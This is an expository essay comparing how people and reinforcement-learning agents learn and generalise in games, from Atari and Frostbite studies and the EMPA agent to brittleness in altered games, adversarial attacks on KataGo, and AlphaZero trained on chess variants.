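In the Atari game Frostbite, the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. Each hop onto a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) used the game to compare people with DQN. After 924 hours of play, almost 500 times as long as a professional game tester had practiced, DQN reached less than 10% of the tester's score. An improved version eventually reached 83%, but it was at 19% after 116 hours and under 3.5% after two hours.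 Random play gets about 1.5%.

Two of the paper's authors also tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on video. Within 20 minutes of practice, each had a session that beat the tester's average of 4,335 points, scoring 7,810 and 6,710. Lake and colleagues call these experiments informal. A high score in one session is easier to achieve than a high average, and researchers who study the game are not typical beginners.

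Lake and colleagues think people and DQN differ in more than learning speed. Someone who has learned Frostbite can try to get the lowest possible score, beat a friend by only a little, or finish each level at the last possible moment. DQN would need substantial retraining for each of these goals, because it has learned which actions raise the score and has no separate knowledge of what the actions do. Lake and colleagues did not test people on the new goals, but most players could almost certainly attempt them. A learner that plans using a model of the game can keep the same model when the goal changes and only has to make a new plan.

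In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) collected learning curves from 127 people who were new to one of four games. People reached the tester's level within 15 minutes in Frostbite, Venture and Stargunner, and were approaching it in Amidar. In all four games, they took only a few minutes to pass the score that a refined version of DQN had after 115 hours. The curves somewhat overstate how well people did relative to the tester, because each point is a player's best score so far, while the tester's level is an average over many games.

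The researchers then varied what new Frostbite players knew. One group saw blurred birds, fish, crabs and clams, another read the game's original instruction manual, and a third watched someone else play for a minute and a half.

| Group | Players | Average score in the first game |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71 | 356 |
| Blurred animals | 63 | 417 |
| Watched another player | 72 | 1,144 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 |

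People who read the manual started at a level that otherwise took about five minutes of play to reach. They must have worked out what to do from its description of the objects and the goal, since a manual contains no moves to copy. None of the agents in the Atari comparisons could learn from a manual.

Blurring the objects in Frostbite made no significant difference, which seems to conflict with the platform game, where hiding what objects were more than doubled the time players took. The results may differ because the objects' meanings were more useful in the platform game. A player who sees a key and a door knows what to do. A bird could be food or a threat, and in Frostbite it pushes the player around, which no real bird could do to a person. Players could also still recognise the water, ice and igloo in the blurred version. First-game scores varied so much that the experiment could have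 missed a moderate effect, so it is weaker evidence than the platform game. It still suggests that knowledge of particular things helps only when they behave in the game as they do in real life.

Game designers usually take players' prior knowledge into account. *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (2024) points out that classic games were designed to be easy to understand for people of any age and language. People therefore learn these games quickly partly because of how they were designed.

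### An agent with built-in concepts

One way to find out how much prior knowledge helps is to build it into a machine. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did this with an agent called EMPA in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Its built-in assumptions are that the world contains objects of several kinds, that some chase or avoid others, that objects affect each other only on contact, and that a game ends when the last object of some kind disappears.

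EMPA plays by building a small program that describes the game. If a blue block vanishes when the player touches it, descriptions in which touching destroys blue blocks become more probable, and EMPA assumes the same of every other blue block. To learn more, it looks for two kinds of object it has not yet seen touch and plans a route that brings them together. Once it has a likely description, it uses that description to simulate moves and search for a way to win.

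For the test, the researchers made 90 games from 27 basic ones, and 300 people played six games each. All objects appeared as plain blocks whose colours varied at random between players, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. The researchers measured efficiency as the share of levels won multiplied by the number of levels won per step.

In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps has an efficiency of 0.005, which is the fraction of levels won (5/5) times the number of levels won per step (5/1,000). EMPA and the median person did about this well. The refined DQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won a third. Counting only those steps, its efficiency was 2/5 × 2/250,000, about 1,600 times lower.

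EMPA was more efficient than people in roughly two thirds of the 90 games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs in 79. The refined DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Rainbow did no better on average. These networks were almost certain to do worse, since people usually finished within 1,000 actions and the networks still move at random at that stage. Tsividis and colleagues say they did not choose the networks as serious rivals.

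EMPA shows that a machine with the right priors can learn at a human pace, but not that people use the same priors. Its priors also gave it an unusual amount of help. The agent receives a list of objects and their positions, whereas people have to find them on the screen. It also describes games in a restricted form of the language the researchers used to write them. For games with ten kinds of object, that form allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ descriptions, but about 125 yes-or-no answers would be enough to single out one. An agent that starts from pixels has to learn far more. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in worlds that fit the agent's assumptions less well.

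EMPA learned quickly partly because it used its knowledge to choose what to explore next. When the researchers kept its concepts but replaced its planned exploration with random moves, it failed in many of the games.

Later agents use weaker assumptions. *AXIOM* (2025) builds in a few priors about objects and how they interact, and lets the agent add a part to its model when the existing parts cannot explain what it sees.

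### Core knowledge

The concepts in EMPA come from developmental psychology, and in particular from the theory of core knowledge, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has done most to develop. According to this theory, people have a few separate systems of basic knowledge very early in life. Chollet describes four of them:

- *Objects:* things move as connected wholes, do not pop in and out of existence, and do not pass through each other or act at a distance.
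- *Agents:* some things have goals and pursue them efficiently, so if one shape keeps following another, it may be chasing it.
- *Number:* small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted, whether one sees or hears them.
- *Geometry:* places have distances and directions, and one thing can be inside another.

Other lists are longer. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2023) describes six systems, and *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) counts at least seven by including social groups and other people's mental states.

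Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains that researchers show an infant one scene repeatedly until it loses interest, then change the scene. If the infant looks longer at the new scene, it can probably tell the difference. When the change is that one solid object passes through another, longer looking suggests that the infant noticed something wrong. Infants have such expectations at two months, but they could have learned them in that time.

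Newborns have had less time to learn. *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition* describes infants a few hours old who looked longer at groups of objects when the number of objects matched the number of sounds they were hearing. Fish and insects have similar numerical abilities, which makes an ancient inherited basis more plausible. *Is Empiricism Innate?* reports the usual counterclaim, that powerful learning mechanisms can produce such knowledge soon after birth. This explains babies' abilities at two months better than their abilities at a few hours, but the newborn result covers only number.

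Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, argue that calling core knowledge an innate product of evolution, as Spelke does, doesn't explain how it develops in each child. Margolis and Laurence (2024), by contrast, think in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate* that her six innate systems are too few.

The dispute matters less for video games, because an adult player has had these concepts for decades, wherever they came from. Lake and colleagues take no position on their origin for that reason. But much of the knowledge that helped people in the platform game must be learned, such as the fact that keys open doors or that the left arrow moves a figure left. People who play games also learn that moving up and to the right usually means progress. EMPA lacked the knowledge that a game almost always has just one way to win, so it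 sometimes kept looking for others after people had stopped.

Chollet thinks a fair test of people and machines should rely only on core knowledge, with no words, arrows or other learned symbols. By that standard, ordinary Atari games give people an advantage. He also distinguishes knowledge about the world from priors about how to learn, such as the assumption that events have causes. He thinks a test should control for knowledge about the world but not for priors about learning, because those priors are intelligence, which the test is meant to measure.

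He admits that the boundary is unclear, and where it is drawn affects how to interpret the results of Dubey and colleagues. The most important prior in their experiment is that distinct objects are worth exploring, and the next is that things that look alike behave alike. Both could be considered knowledge about the world, but they are also rules for deciding what to try and how far to generalize. Depending on whether they count as knowledge or as ways of learning, the experiment shows either that much of people's speed comes from what they already know or that people are good learners.

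### Evolution and childhood as experience

Perhaps a comparison between people and machines should include what it took people to acquire their priors. Some researchers told Lake and colleagues that comparing learning speeds is meaningless because people have so much earlier experience, and that evolution amounts to an immense period of training before birth. Lake and colleagues agree that people never start from scratch, but reply that this is why people succeed and that machines should face new tasks with similar resources. This is a good reply for someone who wants to build such machines, but in making it they concede that the ratio of 500 to 1 in Frostbite does not measure learning ability alone.

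Counting childhood as experience makes people look like less efficient learners than some machines but not others. A twenty-year-old who has been awake sixteen hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience. DQN had 924 hours for one game, so if all of the person's waking hours counted, DQN would have needed far less experience to learn Breakout. But OpenAI Five played for 45,000 years, more than two thousand times as long as the person has lived.

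Counting all of childhood against one game is unfair, however, because childhood prepares a person for thousands of other tasks. DQN trained for about 45,000 hours across the 49 Atari games, and that training prepared it for nothing else. A person's waking hours over twenty years come to only about two and a half times as many. Most of those hours taught the person nothing relevant to Atari, and Chollet's measure counts only relevant experience.

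Machines can benefit from earlier games too. Lake and colleagues describe an agent called Actor-Mimic that first learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks. After that, it could use one or two million frames of a new game to reach scores that would otherwise have taken four or five million. Two million frames are still more than nine hours of play, while Lake and colleagues found informally that people needed a few minutes. They doubt that training on more games would close the gap unless the agent also learned reusable parts, such as kinds of objects and causes. General-purpose language models are a much larger test of what earlier experience can do, because they train on an enormous amount of human text before they play.

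Evolution's contribution is harder to count. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* treats evolution as a learning process that built core knowledge into the genome. Chollet argues that it passes on very little information, and only about things that affect survival and stay the same for a very long time. Evolution could have given our ancestors the knowledge that objects are solid, but not knowledge of how to play Frostbite. If evolution counts toward people's learning, the decades researchers spent trying out network designs and keeping those that worked should count toward machines' learning. Lake and colleagues note that researchers still direct the search for better designs themselves.

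*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) says the practical difficulty in comparing two agents is deciding how to weigh built-in structure against earlier experience. Counting experience only from the first frame of a new game avoids this difficulty, as long as we take the result to be the learning speed of the agent together with everything it brought to the game.

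### What remains when the clues are gone

The small game in which Dubey and colleagues tested their agent allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap priors explain. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses and the agent in about four million, or about 1,300 times as many. When new textures hid meanings and affordances, people needed 6,500 presses and the agent still needed about four million, so the ratio fell to about 600. Hiding every visual clue in the larger game made people about eleven times slower. If it slowed them as much in the small game, they would need about 33,000 presses, and the agent would still need about 120 times as many.

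Learning ability therefore explains much of the remaining gap, but not all of it. The players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a figure and that a game has a goal. The agent was an early one, and later agents need much less practice. The 20-minute average also probably makes people look better than they were, because many gave up before the end, even after the researchers more than doubled the pay.

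People also played differently in that version, wandering almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The researchers then built a still harder version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They found it extremely hard to finish themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

But people do not need familiar pictures to learn fast. In the 90 games of coloured blocks, they usually worked out the rules within a few minutes and then won further levels with new layouts. Players couldn't see what the objects were meant to be, but they could see separate objects, and each kind had its own colour. People seem to learn quickly as long as they can tell objects apart and expect things that look the same to behave the same way.

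## Brittleness: what failure in altered games shows

Researchers test whether game-trained agents cope with changes as well as people do by altering a game after training and having the frozen network play the new version.

A player is brittle if its score falls sharply after a change that would hardly trouble someone who is good at the game. This definition needs a standard for which changes are small, because anyone will struggle if enough of the game is different. Chollet's generalization difficulty would provide one, but nobody can compute it. The best practical substitute is to test people on the same altered game.

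Researchers have made four kinds of change, and a failure means something different for each.

| Change | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen levels | A new layout in the same platform game | The agent learned particular layouts |
| Appearance | The same game with different colours or figures | The agent responds to details that don't matter |
| Rules or behaviour | A traffic game in which the cars stand still | The agent relied on a regularity that is now gone |
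| Hostile opponent | A program trained only to beat one other program | The agent has at least one weakness, which may be rare |

When researchers test an agent on new levels, visuals or rules, they usually measure its average performance. A hostile opponent searches for the agent's worst case, so an agent that loses to it nearly every time might still beat everyone else. A 90% failure rate against such an opponent is therefore not comparable with a 90% failure rate on new levels.

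### Tests before 2025

Many Atari cartridges came with several modes of the same game. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN in one mode, tested it in others, and found that it had overfitted to the training mode. When they used standard techniques to reduce overfitting, the network learned more general features and could then learn a similar mode with less practice than a network trained from scratch. The earlier training was therefore still useful, even though the network had failed when first tested in a new mode.

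In the same year, Witty and colleagues published *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They put a trained agent into situations only slightly different from those it usually reached. The agent often chose bad actions, even though the researchers had not selected the situations to make it fail.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) built CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels, and varied how many levels an agent could practise on. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, agents did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and some gap remained even with 16,000. Most Atari games have far less variety, so training on one of them does little to make an agent learn anything that would carry over.

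### Atari games made easier

A new mode or level may also be harder than the old one, and people do worse at harder games too. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making games easier. Their software, HackAtari, changes values in the memory of a running game. In Kangaroo, for example, it can prevent the monkeys that attack the player from appearing.

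The researchers trained agents with several learning methods for 200 million frames per game, then tested them without further training on about 30 variations of 17 games. They also ran a study with people on 15 games. In that study, 160 participants finished, and the researchers kept the results of about 130.

Delfosse and colleagues measure the effect of a variation as

change = [(*S*ₘ − *R*ₘ) − (*S*ₒ − *R*ₒ)] / |*S*ₒ − *R*ₒ|

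where *S* is the agent's score, *R* is the score of random play, and the subscripts stand for the modified and the original game. Subtracting random play matters because an easier game may give points to anyone. A change of 0 means that the agent kept its whole advantage over random play, and −1 means that it lost all of it.

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth until one has 21 points, and the agent's score is its points minus its opponent's. Suppose that an agent wins the original by 20 points on average, and that random play loses both versions by 20. If the agent only breaks even in the altered version, its advantage over random play falls from 40 points to 20, so its change is (20 − 40) / 40 = −0.5. It still plays far better than random.

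The agents' performance dropped sharply across the simplified games, while people's did not. One of the clearest cases is Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Stopping the cars leaves a person little to do but keep walking, yet Delfosse and Blüml (2025) report on their project page that agents failed to cross in this version.

One exception was agents trained with IMPALA, a method that collects play from many copies of a game at once. They stayed above the human level on average in the altered games. An agent can do this even after a large drop. If it starts at four times the human level and loses half its score, it still scores twice the human level. The size of the drop shows how much the agent's skill depended on the original version, even if the remaining score shows that it can still play. An average above the human level can also hide total failure in a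 few games, as it does in Atari 100k.

People played Ms. Pac-Man worse when the maze was new. A new maze is closer to an unseen level than to a simplification, since the player has to find new routes and places to escape. A drop in an agent's performance there is therefore weaker evidence against it than its failure on a road without traffic.

The human study also had few participants for 15 games. Unless most of them played several games, each game had only a handful of players, which is enough to detect a collapse in performance like the agents' but not a modest change. The paper is still a preprint, which Delfosse and Blüml presented at two workshops in 2025.

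A follow-up supports the earlier study's main result. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that anyone can edit the rules directly. They trained agents on 15 of these games with PPO, a widely used learning method, for 10 million steps each, and then tested them on altered versions. Scores fell for most combinations of game and alteration and rarely rose. In several games, agents failed when only the appearance of the objects changed.

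The agents also found the same shortcuts in the rewritten games as in the originals, including Kangaroo and Bank Heist, so the shortcuts are unlikely to come from an oddity in the original software. Delfosse and colleagues say that an agent trained on the original game cannot simply be moved to the rewritten one, because tiny differences in how the two programs work are enough to disrupt its play. A person would probably not notice most of those differences.

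### Watching the wrong paddle

Researchers have a good idea of why the agents fail in altered versions of Pong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric* (2025) reports that trained agents choose their moves based mainly on the position of the opponent's paddle and largely ignore the path of the ball.

This works because the computer opponent always follows the ball up and down. Suppose the ball leaves the opponent's side at height 40 and reaches the agent's side at height 100. The opponent's paddle rises with it, so an agent that copies the paddle's height will be near 100 when the ball arrives. The agent can win nearly every point without using the ball's position.

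In HackAtari's version, the opponent stands still after it returns the ball. This makes the opponent easier to beat and the game no harder for a player who watches the ball. But the opponent's paddle stays at 40 when the ball arrives at 100, so an agent that copies the paddle's position is in the wrong place. It catches the ball only when the shot is nearly straight.

The opponent's paddle is a shortcut, a regularity that yields high scores in training but is not what the game is about. Scores in ordinary Pong can't show whether an agent relies on it, because following the paddle works almost as well as following the ball, but scores in the altered game can.

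The change is also small in Chollet's terms, at least by a rough estimate. "Move to the height of the ball" and "move to the height of the other paddle" are short programs of about the same length, and replacing a single object turns one into the other. Very few bits of the solution are missing, so the generalization difficulty is low, at least if one can already pick out the objects on the screen, and failure at low difficulty counts most against a player.

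A shortcut can also leave most of an agent's abilities intact. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the far right end. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) moved the coin elsewhere. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. A low score here would mean that the agent had learned to pursue the end of the level, not that it had forgotten how to play. In Pong, by contrast, the shortcut replaced a skill the game was supposed to require.

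### Attacks on Go programs

Go programs also have a serious weakness, even though they search thousands of continuations and train by self-play against opponents that improve along with them. This suggests that brittleness is not only a fault of Atari agents, which have no search and choose each move almost by reflex.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on KataGo, a leading program that learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. The researchers froze KataGo's weights and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by getting KataGo to make a particular kind of blunder, not by playing Go well in general.

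In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In what researchers call the cyclic attack, the adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late, and loses all of it at once.

More search does not reliably help. The adversary could beat KataGo even when KataGo simulated ten million lines of play per move, a search that would take AlphaZero about two minutes at its chess speed. The search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so if the network wrongly rates the ring as safe in most of them, searching more of them repeats the error.

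One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. Other programs therefore share KataGo's weakness. It probably comes from something they have in common, such as learning mainly from games against themselves, in which rings of this kind seldom decide the result.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tests three defences. One adds positions from cyclic attacks to the training data. Another alternates between training an adversary and training the Go program to resist it. The third replaces the usual type of network with a different one. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary.

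In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two further adversaries to its training data. The researchers then retrained an existing adversary, and it won 56% of its games against the updated program, which was simulating 65,536 lines per move. The new attack used a larger, longer ring. The defence had some effect, since the original attack won more often against the undefended program. But if KataGo had learned to count the empty points around a ring of any shape, a longer ring should not have made much difference. It seems to have learned more about the particular rings it was shown than about rings in general.

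Despite these results, KataGo remains far stronger than any person against opponents who don't know the trick. But it makes a mistake that a good amateur would avoid, and a rare weakness of this sort is also the most likely explanation for OpenAI Five's few defeats.

### From brittleness to a lack of intelligence

The title of the HackAtari paper draws a conclusion about intelligence, and getting there from a table of falling scores takes several steps.

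1. An agent plays the original game as well as people or better.
2. The altered game asks for nothing that a player who understood the original would lack.
3. The agent's score collapses in the altered game.
4. So the agent's original score did not come from understanding the game.
5. Intelligence requires that kind of understanding.
6. So the agent is not intelligent, however high its original score.

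Researchers most need to check the second step, and to do so for each variation. It holds for Pong with an idle opponent, which people play without difficulty, but it is doubtful for the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Some alterations in JAXtari turn bonuses into penalties, and a player who had never seen the new rule would collect them too. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that not every modification is a meaningful test, since some change the goal or the best way to play. They recommend reporting simplifications separately from changes in appearance, rules and rewards.

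Step 4 is convincing for Pong because researchers know what the agents were using instead of the ball, but it is less convincing for KataGo. KataGo judges one class of positions badly, so its grasp of Go is incomplete, but it would be odd to say it has no grasp of the game when it judges almost every position better than a professional does.

Even when the first four steps hold, the fifth depends on what one means by intelligence, and brittleness affects the two readings differently. On the performance reading, which treats superhuman play as intelligence within a domain, the results narrow that domain. A Pong agent that fails when its opponent stands still was superhuman only against one particular opponent, not at Pong in the ordinary sense. This weakens the performance reading for Atari, but only slightly for Go.

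If intelligence means learning efficiency, brittleness is a weakness in the frozen network but only indirect evidence about the learning system that produced it. That system could produce brittle networks and still repair them quickly. Testing this would require letting it practise the altered game and measuring how much practice it needs.

### Replies on behalf of the agents

Unlike a frozen network, people can learn during the test. A player who misses the ball a few times in altered Pong will pay more attention to it, but the agent will make the same mistake in the last rally as in the first. If human scores cover a whole session, they may be stable partly because people learned as they played. A fairer comparison would use only people's first few rallies, or let the agent continue training for as many frames as people played.

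This objection refutes the claim that the learning method could not handle the altered game. It does not explain why a system should have to learn anything when the change requires no new skill. It also would not satisfy someone who has to rely on the network as it is, because AlphaZero, KataGo and the Atari agents all play with fixed weights. Retraining AlphaZero for new chess rules shows what happens when learning can resume.

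A defender can also point out that training never rewarded the behaviour that the test demands. In ordinary Pong, an agent earns nothing extra for watching the ball instead of the paddle. Both rules fit everything it has experienced, so we can call one a mistake only by using knowledge that the agent lacks. People watch the ball because they already know that ball games are about the ball. They also fail when such knowledge misleads them, like the players who all walked to the princess and missed the rewards hidden elsewhere.

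This explanation is persuasive, since an agent without that prior knowledge had little chance of choosing correctly. But the failure still counts against the agent if we judge intelligence by learning efficiency, because Chollet wants to measure how well a system copes with what its training left uncertain. The explanation also fits Go poorly, since KataGo's later training rewarded resistance to cyclic attacks and a new cyclic attack still beat it more often than not.

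The strongest practical objection is that varied training reduces brittleness. Agents that practise on thousands of CoinRun levels handle new ones much better than agents that practise on a few hundred. If the opponent in Pong sometimes stood still during training, an agent that copied its paddle would lose points and so have a reason to watch the ball. Delfosse and colleagues propose JAXtari as a remedy, since it can run 100 million steps of a game in under an hour on one graphics processor while varying the rules and pictures.

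Brittleness is therefore not a permanent property of neural networks, and it does not prove that they can only memorise. But overcoming it can take thousands of training levels, far more than a person needs, and developers have to decide what to vary. An agent trained against idle opponents may still fail when the ball changes speed. Each variation that developers add to training also makes later success on that variation less informative, because it is no longer new to the agent. In Go, developers knew the exact weakness and could generate as many examples as they liked, but they made the attack less effective without eliminating it.

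## Adaptation: retraining AlphaZero for new chess rules

A frozen network cannot adjust to new rules, but its developers can train another network for them. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained networks for nine altered versions of chess. They sought versions that top players might enjoy, since professionals now prepare long openings at home with computers and draw many of their games. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, studied the games AlphaZero played in each version.

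### Nine versions of chess

Each version changes one main rule but keeps the same board, pieces and starting positions. Two versions restrict castling, a move that shifts the king and a rook in a single turn and usually takes the king to safety. Another changes the rule for stalemate, which is normally a draw and happens when a player is not in check but has no legal move. Most of the others change how pawns move.

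| Version | Changed rule | White's score | Plausible openings (trillions) | Knight, in pawns | Queen, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | none | 50.8% | 2.6 | 3.05 | 9.50 |
| No castling | no castling at all | 51.3% | 1.0 | 2.97 | 9.49 |
| No castling (10) | no castling in the first ten moves | 50.4% | 1.4 | 3.14 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | pawns never move two squares | 50.3% | 82,400 | 2.95 | 9.62 |
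| Stalemate wins | forcing stalemate wins | 51.1% | 4.0 | 2.95 | 8.96 |
| Torpedo | pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 54.0% | 1.3 | 2.25 | 7.12 |
| Semi-torpedo | pawns may also move two squares from their third row | 50.9% | 55 | 2.72 | 8.30 |
| Pawn-back | pawns may step back one square | 50.1% | 107 | 2.65 | 9.39 |
| Pawn-sideways | pawns may step sideways | 50.5% | 685 | 1.80 | 5.92 |
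| Self-capture | players may take their own pieces | 50.8% | 1.4 | 3.10 | 9.42 |

White's score comes from 1,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at one minute per move, with a draw counted as half a win. The openings column gives the estimated number of opening sequences, each with ten moves per side, that the network rates as worth playing.

In every version, AlphaZero drew more often when it had longer to think. Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No castling and Stalemate wins produced fewer draws than ordinary chess. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later account of the same experiment, reports that the stalemate rule led to only 2.4% fewer draws at one second per move and 0.8% fewer at one minute. Pawn one square was among the versions with the most draws, yet it has about 32,000 times as many plausible openings as ordinary chess.

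The piece values come from a simple formula that predicts the result of a game from the difference in how many of each piece the two players have. It ignores where the pieces stand, but for ordinary chess it gives values close to those in chess books. In Pawn-sideways, a knight is worth less than two pawns, and AlphaZero often favoured giving up a knight or bishop for two pawns, which beginners learn is normally a bad trade in ordinary chess.

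Nobody had an opponent of known strength for the new versions, so Tomašev and colleagues could only assume that the nine networks were as strong as the one for ordinary chess. They thought this reasonable because the rule changes were mostly minor, the training was the same, and the games seemed high in quality.

### From a deleted rule to a trained player

To prepare AlphaZero for No-castling chess, the engineers removed castling from the legal moves. They kept the network's design, the search and the training settings the same, and gave AlphaZero no advice about where a king should go instead.

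Training then started from random weights, again by self-play. The program added noise to the network's initial move probabilities so that it would also try less obvious moves.

Suppose a side that leaves its king in the centre loses more often in these games than one that walks it toward a corner. The network then learns to give lower values to positions with a king in the centre, and the search avoids them. Later games contain more king walks, so the network can learn when to begin one.

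Training ran for a million weight updates, each based on 4,096 positions. The trained player is slow to bring its king to safety. In one line it favours when White opens with the queen's pawn, White moves the king one square sideways on move 8, advances the pawn in front of the nearby rook on move 10, and puts the king behind its pawns only on move 18.

AlphaZero also lost its preference for the Berlin Defence, an opening that White usually answers by castling. In ordinary chess, AlphaZero strongly prefers this defence as Black when White starts by moving the king's pawn two squares. Kramnik used it in his 2000 title match against Kasparov. He also noticed that attack and active pieces mattered more in No castling because both kings were exposed, while the later stages of the game followed familiar patterns.

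### What the chess network would have been worth

None of the nine networks used what AlphaZero had learned about ordinary chess, whereas a chess player who hears that castling is forbidden keeps the rest of their knowledge.

Tomašev and colleagues estimated how much a player's knowledge of openings would have to change. They compared the first guesses of the network for ordinary chess with those of each new network. They define a network's number of candidate moves in a position as

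*m* = exp(−Σ *p* log *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to each legal move. If it divides its probability equally between two moves, it has two candidates.

Suppose the ordinary network splits its probability evenly between moves A and B, and the new network splits its probability evenly between B and C. The researchers take the larger of the two probabilities for each move and rescale the results to add up to 1. Each move then gets a third, so a player of ordinary chess would need to consider three candidate moves instead of two.

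In Torpedo, a player needs no extra candidates for the first move. The new network gives 66% of its probability to moving the queen's pawn two squares, which is also the ordinary-chess network's most probable move, at 38%. In Pawn one square, four one-square pawn moves get 60% of the probability, compared with 13% in ordinary chess, but the difference shrinks as the opening goes on. This comparison, which covers only openings and first guesses, suggests that the ordinary-chess network would have been a useful starting point for some versions, but it does not show how much practice that would have saved.

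In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of reuse by training AlphaZero-like networks on board games and then moving them to variants or different games. They copied the weights for input grids that had the same meaning in both games, such as those showing where one player's pieces are. Weights for grids without a match started at random values, or at zero when the network had to play without further training.

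Some networks played the new game successfully at once, and others did better after further training, but in some cases the old weights clearly hurt performance. Matching pieces between games also relied partly on people, who had given similar pieces the same names in different versions of chess. A human chess player would see which pieces correspond without being told.

Other researchers have tested chess networks, without retraining them, in Chess960, also called Fischer random or Freestyle chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a small network was rated 2054 in fast games of ordinary chess on Lichess, but only 1539 in Chess960. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 1539 would score about 5% of the points against one rated 2054.

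But Lichess rates the two formats separately, and another result shows why this matters. The network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) scored 30% in Chess960 against opponents with an average rating of 2041. In very fast ordinary chess, it scored about 45% against opponents who averaged only 1572. If the ratings were comparable, the network would have played better in Chess960, which it had not trained on. The opponents also differed, as they were people in 57% of the Chess960 games but only 14% of the others. Neither result reliably measures how much skill a network loses when the starting position changes.

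### Grandmasters under new rules

People can play a new version of chess as soon as they hear the rule, but they bring old habits to it. The first tournament without castling was held in Chennai in January 2020, with little time for each game. In one game, Kalyan Arjun developed a knight to its usual square on his fourth move. AlphaZero would have kept that square free for a pawn that could shelter the king. Both Arjun and his opponent, D. Gukesh, then waited too long to move their kings to safety, by AlphaZero's assessment.

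Kramnik adapted his openings more quickly. Against Boris Gelfand, he answered White's first move by pushing the pawn in front of his king's rook two squares, which would be odd in ordinary chess but is a strong idea without castling. He had an advantage because he had studied AlphaZero's games.

In Chennai, 89% of the games had a winner. Kramnik had predicted more wins and losses while the game was unfamiliar to players, but fast games produce mistakes under any rules. When he and Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, played a four-game match without castling in 2021, they drew three of the games (Ahmed, 2021, *Vishy Anand wins No-Castling World Masters against Kramnik*).

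Anand won the match by 2.5 to 1.5, even though Kramnik had researched the format (ChessBase, 2021). With only one decisive game, the match is weak evidence about the value of preparation. In an interview published by ChessBase, Anand called no-castling chess "an alien game" and said that he wanted to castle all the time. It was less alien to him than that suggests, since he had not castled in five games of his 2008 title match (The Spectator, 2021).

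Chess960 changes the opening more, because players cannot prepare for every starting position. The general principles of chess still apply, but ChessBase's *Classical chess or Fischer Random?* warns against transferring classical opening principles directly. Magnus Carlsen, who has led the world rankings in ordinary chess since 2011, won the Freestyle world championship in February 2026, as ETV Bharat's *Freestyle Chess World Championship* (2026) reports.

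Both players struggled in the final. VnExpress' *Carlsen lần đầu vô địch cờ vua 960 thế giới* (2026) reports that Carlsen's opponent, Fabiano Caruana, spent nearly five minutes on his first move of the third game. Carlsen made mistakes on moves 14 and 15 and reached a lost position, but won after Caruana ran short of time. Skill at ordinary chess seems to carry over well enough for the top player to stay on top, but one tournament cannot show how closely the two skills are related, and Wesley So and Hikaru Nakamura had won the two earlier titles.

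### When expertise gets in the way

Experts sometimes adapt less easily than beginners. *Expertise as mental set* describes a 1989 experiment by Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg in which expert bridge players had more trouble than novices when the bidding procedure changed. The paper also cites a study in which experienced accountants were less likely than novices to correctly apply a rule they had just read that disallowed some standard tax deductions.

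Experts can have a harder time adapting than novices, probably because they carry out practised procedures automatically and have to suppress the old procedure as well as learn the new one. A novice has less to suppress, but the expert may still play better.

Chess players can lose much of their advantage even when the rules stay the same. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2009) tested experts who had similar overall strength but specialised in different openings. They remembered positions and solved problems from their own openings about as well as players one standard deviation stronger. They also examined fewer moves in these positions, and followed them further ahead, than in unfamiliar ones.

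Expertise can also protect against rigidity. In *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?* (2008), players tried to solve chess problems that had a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one, but it hindered stronger players less.

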